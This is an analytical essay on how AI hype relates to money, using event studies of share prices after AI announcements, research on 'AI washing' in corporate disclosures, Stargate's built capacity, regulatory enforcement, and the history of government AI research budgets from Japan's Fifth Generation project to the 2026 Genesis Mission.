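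### An event study of 14 September 2026

Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development on a Saturday, when the stock exchanges were closed. The following Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 3.3 percent and the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell 0.5 percent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Nvidia's shares might have fallen somewhat even without the essay, because the whole market was down.

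An *event study* estimates how much. The researcher first measures how closely a share follows the market, usually from a year of earlier daily prices. If the share tends to move 1.5 percent when the market moves 1 percent, its sensitivity, or *beta*, is 1.5. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return that this sensitivity predicts. With an assumed beta of 1.5, Nvidia's abnormal return was:

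−3.3 − (1.5 × −0.5) = −3.3 + 0.75 = −2.55 percentage points

The full formula also includes the share's average daily gain, which is too small to matter here. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) gives slightly larger falls of 3.4 and 0.6 percent, which produce a result of −2.5 points.

The choice of beta makes little difference on such a quiet day. A beta of 1 gives −2.8 points and a beta of 2 gives −2.3. It matters more that Nvidia is part of the index. If Nvidia made up a tenth of it, Nvidia's fall would account for 0.33 of the 0.5 points. Subtracting the market's fall would then remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

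Nvidia's shares also move a lot on ordinary days. If their daily return, after allowing for the market, had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a gap of at least 2.55 points in either direction would occur on about one trading day in five. Nvidia's fall alone is therefore weak evidence that the essay had any effect.

Other news may also have moved share prices. Over the same weekend, Altman said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7 percent in Tokyo, and the delay may have hurt them more than the talk of a slowdown. On Monday, oil neared $110 a barrel, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5 percent for the first time in nearly three years. Subtracting the market's move from Nvidia's removes the effect of such news only if the news moved Nvidia's shares and the market in their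 usual proportion.

### Why chipmakers fell and some cloud companies rose

The differences between companies are better evidence than Nvidia's fall. By late Monday morning, shares in the chip companies Intel, AMD and Marvell had dropped between 5 and 6 percent. Yet Alphabet, Google's parent, had risen almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent. All three spend enormous sums on AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained this by arguing that if AI progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already had.

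If a cloud company takes in $100 billion a year from its operations and spends $80 billion of that on data centres, it has $20 billion left. If a slowdown lets it cut that spending to $50 billion, it has $50 billion left without selling anything more, but chipmakers and builders lose $30 billion in income. The cloud company's gain lasts only as long as customers keep its existing data centres busy.

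This explanation doesn't fit Amazon, the largest cloud provider, which fell about 1.6 percent that morning. But the split seems to have lasted through the day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that communication services, which includes Alphabet and Meta, closed up 2.79 percent, while technology closed down 1.67 percent. Choe adds that some software stocks that had tumbled on fears of AI competitors rose sharply, including Autodesk by 7.8 percent and Adobe by 5.3 percent. News that AI might advance more slowly would help Autodesk and hurt AMD, while higher oil prices and interest rates wouldn't obviously do both.

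Amodei's warning and the support it received probably led investors to move money. The effect was modest for a warning that AI could take over the internet within a year, but investors may have been more doubtful that AI development would slow than that the danger was real. Luria pointed out that no laboratory had announced a moratorium on training, and said that until they did, they were "not actually slowing down."

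Anthropic's share price would be the most useful one for judging whether warnings advertise the company that issues them, but its shares weren't yet publicly traded.

### Nvidia's $593 billion loss

Nvidia's shares fell much further, by 17 percent, on 27 January 2025, the day Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a wake-up call. The company lost about $593 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. The Nasdaq fell 3.1 percent. With the same assumed beta, Nvidia's abnormal return was −17 + 4.65 = −12.35 points, far outside ordinary daily variation.

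This fall came on the 27th, a week after DeepSeek released R1 and its accompanying paper for anyone to download. Nvidia's shares rose over the week of the release. The model had not changed by the 27th, but many more people were talking about it, and over the weekend DeepSeek's chatbot had become the most popular free app in Apple's American store. If prices responded only to advances in the technology, most of the fall should have come days earlier.

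This is unusually good evidence that attention to an advance can move a great deal of money separately from the advance itself. It isn't conclusive, because the app's popularity was also news about demand for DeepSeek's product, and specialists may have needed a few days to test the model. Investors also disagreed about what R1 meant for chip sales. Some thought efficient models would reduce the need for chips, while others thought cheaper AI would be used so much more that chip sales would grow. Nvidia's shares regained about 9 percent the next day.

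Later prices don't show which side was right. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that Nvidia reached a record high on 6 October 2026 and then lost 47.5 percent, or more than $2.5 trillion, by 20 November. These figures imply that the company was then worth a little under $3 trillion, about the same as at the close on the day of the DeepSeek fall. Selling in January 2025 would therefore have seemed a mistake at the October 2026 peak but a reasonable decision six weeks later.

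On 20 November alone, Nvidia fell 14 percent and the Nasdaq 5.3 percent. Nvidia's estimated abnormal return that day is −8.7 percentage points with a beta of 1, but −3.4 with a beta of 2. Bomey lists several causes, including doubts about AI spending, tighter credit, Huang's exit amid a scandal, and a report that regulators were investigating Nvidia's accounting. The company had just reported very strong demand for its chips. An event study can estimate the size of the abnormal fall, but it can't show how much each cause contributed.

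### Comparing what firms say with whom they employ

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying thousands of smaller announcements instead of one dramatic day. Managers of listed companies present their results to investors every three months on an *earnings call*. Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Hype or Reality?* that the number of sentences about AI on these calls rose more than fivefold in the period after ChatGPT's release.

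In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) tested whether talk about AI predicted action at 721 American firms between 2016 and mid-2024. Li left out the information and technology industries to focus on firms that might use AI rather than sell it, and included only firms that had discussed AI at least once.

The measure of talk is the share of a manager's prepared remarks taken up by AI terms, with more weight for terms closer in meaning to "AI" in that year's calls:

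AI talk = 100 × (sum of each term's similarity to "AI" × number of times it occurs) ÷ total words

Li first used ChatGPT to select passages in which a firm claimed to be currently investing in AI with its own skilled staff. If a manager speaks 4,000 words and says "machine learning" ten times, and the phrase has a similarity of 0.8, the score is 100 × (0.8 × 10) ÷ 4,000 = 0.2. The sample average was only about 0.009, because in most quarters most firms said nothing that passed the filter.

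Li calls the measure of action "AI walk" and takes it from employees' online résumés:

AI walk = 100 × current AI-related positions ÷ all positions with descriptions in the previous quarter

A firm with four AI positions among 1,000 would score 0.4, which is about average. The measure seems to reflect real AI work, since firms that scored higher than usual later filed more AI patents. Firms that talked about AI more than usual filed slightly fewer.

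Firms that discussed AI more also employed more AI staff, but this doesn't show that their talk was honest, because large, well-funded firms tend to do more of both. Li therefore compared each firm with itself at other times, using *firm fixed effects*, which remove the influence of anything about a firm that stays the same. In that comparison, how much a firm had talked about AI in the previous two years didn't predict its share of AI staff. The estimates are close to zero and fairly precise, so Li is unlikely to have missed a large effect.

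Li's measure may miss some sincere plans because firms can now buy AI as a service. A manager might intend to build a system, then discover that a subscription is enough, and the measure would record no action. Exaggeration by employees can't explain why Li found no connection. Employees may add fashionable terms to their résumés when their employer starts talking about AI, but that would make the firm's talk look more truthful than it was.

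That objection could also explain a change over time. Talk about AI predicted later AI hiring before 2019, but not afterwards. Perhaps more firms without serious plans began talking about AI once investors liked to hear it, which would fit the theory of strategic talk, or perhaps firms had more ready-made AI to buy.

Evidence on executive pay supports the first explanation. Li compared firms whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price with those whose chief executives had the least. After ChatGPT's release, AI talk rose about 0.9 standard deviations more in the first group, but AI staffing rose less than 0.1 more.

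### Early gains and later losses

Li found that firms that talked about AI one standard deviation more had abnormal returns about 0.25 percentage points higher over the three days around an earnings announcement. (Li writes "0.25 basis points", a hundredth of that, but the results make sense only in percentage points.) For a company worth $10 billion, 0.25 percentage points is $25 million in market value, a tiny amount compared with spending on data centres.

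Li detected no clear initial difference in returns between firms that backed their AI talk with hiring and firms that did not. After 360 trading days, more AI talk was associated with a return 1.4 points higher at firms that employed AI staff. For firms that had no AI staff during the following year, Li estimates a penalty of 2.6 points, which more than cancelled that gain. Funds that specialised in AI shares also tended to avoid firms that talked about AI without hiring for it.

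The early gain is harder to interpret because Li's results table pairs the returns around each announcement with talk from the previous quarter. If the table is labelled correctly, investors were not reacting only to what they had just heard, and the talk may have been a sign of something else that later pleased them.

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, looked for the same pattern from 2018 to mid-2025 among about 2,300 listed Chinese firms outside finance and information technology. To measure exaggeration, they started with the density of AI terms in a firm's reports and presentations. An AI model then compared the charts with the text and gave an exaggeration score, which was near 0 for a chart with real performance figures and near 1 for a stock picture beside grand claims. They multiplied the density by one plus this score, so a score of 0.8 raised the final measure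 80% above the density alone.

Wen and Guo measured action by combining the quality of a firm's patents, its investment in software and similar assets, and the share of pay that went to technical staff. They too found that talk didn't predict action once they compared each firm with itself over time. At firms that had trouble raising money, more talk preceded slightly less investment.

The early gains and later losses were both larger than in America. Wen and Guo classed a firm as AI washing if it ranked in the top 30 percent of its industry for talk about AI but in the bottom half for investment over the next year. These firms had also been unusually keen on blockchain and the metaverse when those were fashionable, but there was no sign that they had built a business on either. Some managers apparently promote whatever investors are excited about.

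Wen and Guo also report that industries with more exaggeration later produced fewer high-quality patents. A one-unit increase in an industry's average score, which is a very large change for a whole industry, was followed by about 12 percent fewer applications the next year and 15 percent fewer the year after. They conclude that hype draws money and talent away from real research. This is possible, but an industry with little to invent may have more reason to exaggerate, and they can't easily rule that out.

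Wen and Guo compare the share of AI washing in their sample with a figure of 10.8 percent that they attribute to Li, but Li's paper doesn't contain that figure. They also describe early gains that last three to six months, although their table covers only the seven days around an announcement and then a 180-day period.

### Buzzwords and substance

In *Research in Commotion* (2025), Paul Soto, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, tried to separate substance from fashionable vocabulary in earnings calls. Soto used a language model to measure how closely the answers on these calls resembled the summaries of influential computer science papers from the previous three years. An executive who explained how the firm had adapted a particular kind of model would score high. Soto separately counted how often each firm used the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning".

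Soto calculated abnormal returns using five factors instead of the market alone. These account for patterns such as small companies sometimes doing better or worse as a group than large ones. The table compares the results with those of the other two studies. Each row shows the difference associated with the measure being one standard deviation higher.

| Measure | Early abnormal return | Later |
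|---|---|---|
| AI talk (Li) | +0.25 points in 3 days | Extra loss of 2.6 points after 360 days if the firm had no AI staff |
| Exaggeration (Wen and Guo) | +1.26 points in 7 days | Extra loss of 7.4 points after 180 days if investment was low |
| Resemblance to research (Soto) | +0.24 points in 1 day | No detectable effect after 60 days |
| Buzzwords (Soto) | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

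Differences in measurement may explain why investors ignored buzzwords in Soto's study but rewarded AI talk in Li's. Soto counted two phrases wherever they appeared, while Li kept only passages in which a manager described current work by the firm's own staff. Li's "talk" is therefore closer to what Soto calls substance. Investors may be much better at ignoring managers who merely say "artificial intelligence" than at spotting those who describe projects that hardly exist.

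Soto also found that firms' capital expenditure grew about one percentage point faster for roughly a year after a rise in research-like discussion. The same relationship held between 2004 and 2015, long before ChatGPT. The discussion preceded the spending but needn't have caused it, since a manager who has already approved a new computing centre has more to discuss. Soto found no detectable effect on productivity or employment.

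Companies' vague talk about AI has grown faster than their detailed talk. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, examined official filings by companies that had belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, from 2017 to 2025. Passages about AI were 6.3 times as frequent after 2022 as in the years up to then, but passages in which a firm reported actually using AI were only 3.3 times as frequent. The share of AI passages that reported actual use fell from about 26 percent to 13 percent.

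Much of the remainder was general or unclear, and very little of the growth came from concrete plans or trials. These passages aren't necessarily hype, because companies also have to tell investors about risks. A warning that AI might help hackers, for example, counts as a passage that mentions AI without reporting its use. Karasan's result shows that counting mentions of AI greatly exaggerates how fast firms were adopting it, even by the firms' own account.

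### Four companies and most of the money

AI talk predicts little at the typical firm, but it seems to predict investment in the economy as a whole surprisingly well. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) counted a listed American company as positive about AI in a given quarter if its sentences about AI on earnings calls contained many more positive words than negative ones, relative to the length of the call. By late 2025 almost one in four listed firms met this standard.

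Those firms accounted for all the growth in listed companies' capital expenditure and research and development spending since the start of 2024. The other firms' combined capital expenditure shrank slightly. In the first three quarters of 2025, investment grew about 25 percentage points faster at the positive firms than at the rest.

Most of this came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Investment by positive firms added 11 percentage points to growth in 2025, and the largest 1 percent of companies accounted for 10 of those points. Many of the smaller positive firms barely increased their investment, as we would expect from Li's results.

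A simple example shows how both results can hold. Suppose 100 companies speak enthusiastically about AI. Four of them raise their annual investment from $50 billion each to $80 billion, and the other 96 keep investing $1 billion each. Total investment rises about 40 percent, from $296 billion to $416 billion, and enthusiastic companies account for the whole increase. Yet at 96 of the 100 companies, enthusiasm was not followed by any increase in investment. Li gave each firm's quarterly record the same weight, while the San Francisco Fed added up dollars.

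The studies also measured different kinds of action. Li counted AI staff outside the technology sector, while the San Francisco Fed counted spending on buildings, equipment and research, mostly within that sector. A data centre costs billions of dollars but needs few employees.

None of this shows that optimism caused the spending. Strong sales of AI services would make a cloud company both optimistic and eager to build. An executive who has already ordered $20 billion of chips also has a strong reason to speak positively about them. And in 2023, when excitement about ChatGPT was widespread, investment grew more slowly at the positive firms than at the others, which is hard to explain if optimism alone drove spending.

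The San Francisco Fed itself emphasises demand. Alphabet spent $24 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2025 and Amazon spent $34.2 billion, and both told investors that cloud customers' demand for AI computing had grown. Both companies needed to justify their spending, but their customers do pay them. The fundamentals account fits this evidence well.

But some of that demand may come from hype. For example, a retailer's managers might read that every competitor is adopting AI and respond by renting computing power from Microsoft. If they hired nobody and built nothing, Li would record talk without action, but Microsoft would see rising sales and might order another data centre. The retailer's enthusiasm would then have contributed to the investment in Microsoft's accounts. To measure this effect, researchers would need to know why customers bought AI services and whether they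 kept paying after trying them.

The San Francisco Fed thinks the four giants are investing partly to serve future customers. It expects a few large companies to bear most of the cost if those customers don't appear.

### Stargate's announced and built capacity

Stargate, the best-known announcement of private AI spending, shows how hard it is to compare promised spending with what is built. On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump presented the project at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies planned to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, including $100 billion immediately. Musk, a rival of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote that they didn't have the money. Nvidia's shares rose about 4 percent the next day, less than a week before their fall linked to DeepSeek.

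The partners aimed for 10 gigawatts of capacity, roughly the output of ten nuclear reactors. In September 2025 they announced five more sites, which brought the planned total to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion. At the end of that month, the only buildings operating were two in Abilene, Texas, with about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity, or 2 percent of the goal.

Such a small share eight months after the announcement doesn't mean the promise was empty, because builders had needed about fifteen months to get the first two buildings running. Even if work on every other site had started the day Trump spoke, at that pace the next buildings would not have been ready until about April 2026.

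The same schedule shows that Trump's announcement didn't cause the part that was running by September 2025, because construction in Abilene began in June 2024, seven months before he took office. The announcement may have helped with later sites, since lenders, power companies and state governments find it easier to commit to a project that a president has endorsed. Or the partners may have put a famous name and a large total on data centres they would have built anyway. Loan agreements and site plans from 2024 would help to distinguish these possibilities by showing how much the companies intended to build before the announcement.

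### Enforcement against AI washing

American regulators have pursued some companies for making unsupported claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its first such cases. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the charges. According to the SEC, Delphia had told clients that its AI used their data to choose investments, when it had no such system.

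In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that its drive-through ordering product removed the need for human order-takers, when people were helping with most of the orders. The SEC imposed no fine. The Federal Trade Commission has brought similar cases on behalf of consumers, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000.

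Two criminal cases involved larger sums. In June 2024 prosecutors charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment company, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million, partly through false claims about its AI. In April 2025 they charged Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $42 million for his shopping app, Nate. Saniger told investors that Nate's AI completed purchases by itself. Prosecutors say that workers in the Philippines made the purchases by hand and that the automation rate was effectively zero.

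If the accusation against Saniger is true, investors can't have been responding to Nate's AI, because the company had hardly any. They may have believed him because AI elsewhere was improving. The $42 million they invested is less than 0.01 percent of the $500 billion promised for Stargate, whose backers had far more opportunity to inspect what they were buying.

These cases also provide little evidence about superiority claims, because American law mostly permits such claims. Courts tend to treat a boast like "the smartest AI in the world" as *puffery*, a statement too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. A 1995 law also gives listed companies considerable protection for forecasts accompanied by meaningful warnings. Saniger faced charges over his description of what his software did at the time, which investigators could check. A listed company that forecasts superintelligence by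 2030 and carefully lists the risks faces much less legal risk, even if the forecast brings in far more money.

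## Research budgets after claims about AI, from the 1980s to 2026

A forecast of superintelligence can attract public money as well as private investment. Governments publish much more detailed budgets than most companies do, but the totals they announce can be misleading. For example, a minister might announce $1 billion for AI research, made up of $600 million requested from the legislature, $300 million that existing programmes would have spent anyway, and $100 million that the government hopes companies will add. If the legislature *appropriates*, or legally provides, half of the request, the new public money is $300 million, and the research agency may take years to pay it out.

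### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) invited foreign experts to Tokyo to hear its plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. These machines would reason from stored knowledge and talk with people in ordinary language. The targets included a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy, and computers that could make 100 million to 1 billion simple logical inferences a second.

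American accounts put the planned cost of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project at about $850 million over ten years, including contributions MITI hoped to get from companies. The government eventually spent about ¥54 billion, much less than Americans had expected. That was worth $225 million at the exchange rate when the work began, roughly ¥240 to the dollar. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* gives the cost as $400 million, which is about right at the 1992 rate.

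The project's engineers built working parallel computers, which divide a task among many processors, and the last one roughly reached the low end of the target speed range. The project fell far short of its language goals. Customers ignored the machines even when MITI gave the software away, partly because ordinary microprocessors had improved so quickly that special hardware for logic offered little advantage.

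People judged the project by whichever promise they remembered. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the project had veered away from AI, but an American computer scientist who had helped host a demonstration thought it was "pretty much on track". According to The New York Times, it also trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. Japanese executives said such programmes could be valuable even if no useful products emerged, but by that standard it is hard to see what would have counted as a failure.

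MITI paid for one more year of work, until March 1993, and Japan then began another joint programme, Real World Computing. This fits the promise-requirement cycle, in which promoters adjust a promise after poor results and keep some of their funding.

### What the alarm cost other countries

In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing to Japan. By 1984, three large programmes had begun abroad.

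| Programme | Money | Aims | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing, United States, from 1983 | $600 million planned for five years, about $1 billion spent over ten | A self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing naval battles | Deep cuts to AI from 1987 |
| Alvey, Britain, from 1983 | £350 million planned, £200 million of it public | Better chips, software and AI, developed jointly with industry | Good research, but no commercial revival |
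| ESPRIT, European Community, from 1984 | 1.5 billion ECU (the euro's forerunner) for the first phase, half of it public | More competitive European computer firms | Renewed until 1998 |

Public funding for these programmes came to about $1.9 billion at the exchange rates of the time, nearly five times the higher estimate of Japan's spending. The foreign reaction may therefore have cost more than the project that provoked it. But this comparison exaggerates the cost of the alarm, because much of the money went to chips and software rather than AI, and governments would have spent some of it anyway.

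The link between claims about AI and research budgets is clearest in Britain. *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, a favourable evaluation, reports that government delegations left the Tokyo conference believing that Japan organised industrial research better and might come to lead the world in computers. Within months, the British government asked John Alvey of British Telecom to chair a committee on how to respond.

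The same evaluation credits the conference with prompting ESPRIT, but Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, had already begun talks with the heads of Europe's largest electronics firms. In the United States, Robert Kahn ran computing research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Robert Cooper was the agency's director. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe Kahn as the American programme's visionary and Cooper as its salesman. Kahn had technical reasons for wanting a bigger programme, and fear of Japan helped Cooper sell it to Congress. DeepSeek later gave American officials a similar argument for policies they already favoured.

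Specific promises made Strategic Computing easier to cut than ESPRIT, whose goal of making Europe competitive was vague enough to survive many disappointing projects. By 1987 Strategic Computing's vehicle could follow a clear road at about 20 kilometres an hour, a real advance in robotics but of little use to an army. That year Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and sharply reduced AI funding. He thought expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists, were little more than clever programming.

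### The Lighthill report

Pessimistic claims can influence budgets too. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill, who did not work on AI, to assess the field. Lighthill reported in 1973 that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised" (quoted in Wilson, 2025, *NLP Meets the World*). He argued that methods that worked on small puzzles would fail on real problems, because the number of possibilities to search would grow explosively. The council reduced its support, and serious AI research survived at only a few British universities.

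British AI was improving when its funding fell. In 1973 an Edinburgh robot called Freddy could pick parts out of a heap and assemble a toy car. The cuts are therefore hard to explain if budgets simply follow advances. However, the council had commissioned the report because it already doubted the field, and Lighthill was right that the methods of the day wouldn't scale. His report may have given the council a respectable reason for cuts it was already considering.

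Lighthill's report is a less plausible cause of the American cuts of the same decade, because Congress had told the Pentagon in 1969, four years before the report appeared, to fund only research with a direct military purpose. The computer scientist James Hendler, whose account Wilson summarises, thinks the American cuts took another five to ten years to have their full effect, because projects already approved continued until they ended. If he is right, measuring research activity only a year or two after a change of mood would miss most of its effect.

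People often call these lean periods "AI winters". In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) objects that the metaphor suggests a regular cycle and treats AI as a single technology, even though many applications continued to develop during the supposed winters.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. The administration compared it to the Manhattan Project and now aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Different parts of the programme's funding are at very different stages.

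| Sum | Purpose or source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | Commitments by over 15 federal agencies | Announced in July 2026 |
| $2.5 billion | Contributions from companies | Pledged by November 2026 |
| $1.2 billion | The Energy Department's new AI and quantum office | Requested for fiscal 2027, but rejected by both chambers of Congress |
| About $468 million | Genesis work in three Energy Department offices | Senate draft for fiscal 2027 |
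| More than $250 million | The first 278 research projects | Awards announced in July 2026 |
| $159 million | Further large projects | Awards announced in October 2026 |

Adding these sums together would count some money twice. The largest comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), which describes the agencies' contributions as research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. Some of these would have existed without Genesis. *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reports some of the agencies' expected contributions. The Defense Department expected to commit more than $200 million from fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027, which had not yet begun. NASA's administrator estimated that his agency would contribute more than $100 million over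 several years.

The companies' contributions include computing time and access to their models. Google, for example, promised $40 million in AI usage and cloud credits. This support could be very useful to a laboratory, but it may cost Google much less than $40 million to provide.

Swayne (2026), in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, includes the Department of Energy's warning that selecting a project did not commit it to providing funding and that it could still cancel negotiations. The October awards came with another $96 million for early-career researchers, according to Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. Some of that may not be new support, because the department had already been funding such researchers for years.

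Congress had already started funding some of this work in July 2025, four months before Trump's Genesis order, when its tax and spending law provided $150 million for scientific AI models. FedScoop reports that in December the department announced $320 million for a shared computing platform, AI models and related projects, then started a competition for at least $293 million. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said the department was using its fiscal 2026 appropriations to launch many of these efforts.

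Excluding ARPA-E, its agency for high-risk energy research, the Department of Energy's AI funding rose 36 percent, from $651.5 million in fiscal 2025 to $888.9 million in fiscal 2026. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows a rise of only 16 percent, from $769.0 million, because its 2025 total includes $117.5 million for ARPA-E and its 2026 total leaves the agency out.

For 2027 the department requested $1.97 billion, more than twice the previous figure. The entire increase was for the new AI and quantum office. AI funding in the rest of the department would have fallen by about 13 percent, from $888.9 million to $769.0 million.

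The $1.2 billion for that office was also existing money, which the administration wanted to take from hydrogen projects funded by a Biden-era infrastructure law (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). The office would have spent it on three AI supercomputers and quantum computing, but the department counted all of it as AI.

By late November 2026 Congress had passed no budget for fiscal 2027, and the department was running on temporary funding at the previous year's level. In *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Wilkinson (2026) quotes Gil as saying, "We are limited by funding". Neither chamber had approved the request, despite a year of comparisons with the Manhattan Project, although the Senate draft would provide a substantial sum.

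### What the money displaced

The administration wanted to cut funding for most other science. For fiscal 2026 it proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research, by 55 percent. Congressional negotiators agreed to cut it by 3.4 percent, according to *Congress set to reject Trump’s major budget cuts* (Mervis, 2026).

Renewable energy fared worse. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding* reports that regular appropriations for energy efficiency and renewables fell by 44 percent, although money moved from the infrastructure law reduced the loss to 10 percent. The administration was already hostile to these programmes for other reasons, so we can't blame the cut on enthusiasm for AI.

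For 2027, the administration proposed cutting the budget of the Energy Department's Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences, by $1.1 billion. The request still gave priority to AI and the Genesis Mission, while biological and environmental research would lose 54 percent of its funding. The administration was promising leadership in AI and proposed buying more computers, but it also proposed cutting research into how to use them. The universities' association AAU calculated that core research in computer science would fall by 40 percent and in applied mathematics by 21 percent.

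Congress again seemed likely to refuse many of these cuts. For example, the Department of Energy requested $1.12 billion for particle physics, but the House bill provides $1.26 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The House amount is slightly more than the field received in 2026.

It is harder to tell whether Genesis has already taken money from other scientists. When the department created the AI and quantum office in November 2025, the journalist Adrian Cho reported that scientists worried it might be carved out of the Office of Science. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has rejected reports that he is diverting research funds.

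The scientists' concern has some basis in the budget. Between fiscal 2025 and 2026, AI funding within the Office of Science rose by $99 million, while the office's regular budget stayed at about $8.24 billion. The office may have taken the $99 million from other work or counted more of its existing work as AI. Money from the infrastructure law could instead have covered the increase. Taxpayers for Common Sense puts the office's 2026 total at $8.4 billion with that money included.

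AAU's figures for core research in materials and chemistry, particle physics, nuclear physics and computing add up to about $1.73 billion in 2026. If the department spread the $293 million for the first Genesis competition evenly over three years, it would pay out about $98 million a year, or nearly 6 percent of that sum. Taking that much from core research would hurt people whose grants were up for renewal, but it couldn't account for cuts of a third or more.

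A budget that Congress has protected can also go unspent. In April 2026 APS News (2026), published by the American Physical Society, reported that the NSF had made about 20 percent of its usual number of grants, worth about a third of the usual amount. Far fewer scientists had received grants, although the average grant was larger.

### InvestAI

European leaders have announced far larger sums. On 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump presented Stargate, Ursula von der Leyen said that a European initiative called *InvestAI* would mobilise €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion of this. The remaining €50 billion included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", which are data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each.

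Very little of this was new money. The European Commission said the first public money would come from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund. The EU had fixed its seven-year budget in 2020, so the Commission could move money towards AI but couldn't easily add to the total. The money taken from Horizon Europe could have gone to other research.

Von der Leyen promised in July 2024, before Stargate was announced, to give European start-ups access to supercomputers through "AI factories", so Stargate can't have given her the basic idea for InvestAI. But the timing of InvestAI suggests that Stargate may have encouraged her to announce a larger total and bigger data centres. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in building gigafactories, though these didn't commit anyone to building one.

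The research budget also leaves out some costs. Shrishak and Birhane point out that data centres already used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, drawing on the same grid as households.

### Chinese state funding

In 2018 a US Air Force general said that China had spent $12 billion on AI in the previous year and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, checked such claims against Chinese budget documents and grant records. They estimated that the Chinese government had spent between $2 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018. They stressed that the estimate was provisional, but even its upper end is well below the sums that American officials were quoting.

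The gap matters for the theory that governments race because of what they believe about each other. An American official who accepted the general's figure would have thought China was spending at least several times as much as it probably was, and might have asked Congress to match that amount.

Much Chinese support comes through *guidance funds*, in which the state puts up some capital and tries to attract more from local governments, state companies and private investors. In March 2025 officials announced a fund that they hoped would draw in ¥1 trillion (about $138 billion) over 20 years for AI, quantum technology and other fields. That figure was a target for public and private investment combined, not a government budget. Meeting it would mean an average of about $7 billion a year, spread across several industries. The fund's money buys shares in companies, so it isn't comparable with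 American research grants.

China registered a separate AI investment fund of about ¥60 billion on 17 January 2025, three days before DeepSeek released R1. The fund was therefore not a response to the excitement about R1, though many foreigners first heard of the fund after R1's release.

China's central government raised its science and technology budget by 10 percent in 2025, to about ¥398 billion. It doesn't publish a total for AI spending, so we can't tell how much of the increase went to AI or which sciences received less as a result. China didn't need to cut its overall science budget to pay for more AI, whereas the Trump administration proposed doing so in the United States.

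### Large models and narrower research

Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found in 2020 that the diversity of topics in AI papers had stopped growing in the mid-2010s. Papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones and received more citations. Work on *deep learning*, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, had become dominant.

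Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in 2023 that companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. Computing power helps explain this increase. A university that can't afford to train a very large model can't test ideas about such models. Its researchers may then study models that companies have released, or move to a company. In 2023 an American task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on shared computing for academics. A much smaller pilot followed, which relied partly on donated resources.

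Hype is only one possible cause of this concentration. Deep learning spread mainly because it worked better than its rivals at recognising images and speech, and later at language. It is sensible for a field to move towards a much better method, but critics worry that researchers will neglect alternatives that look weak only because nobody has paid to develop them. Japan's Fifth Generation project illustrates the risk of concentration. It focused on logic machines in the 1980s, when researchers elsewhere were reviving the neural networks that later succeeded.

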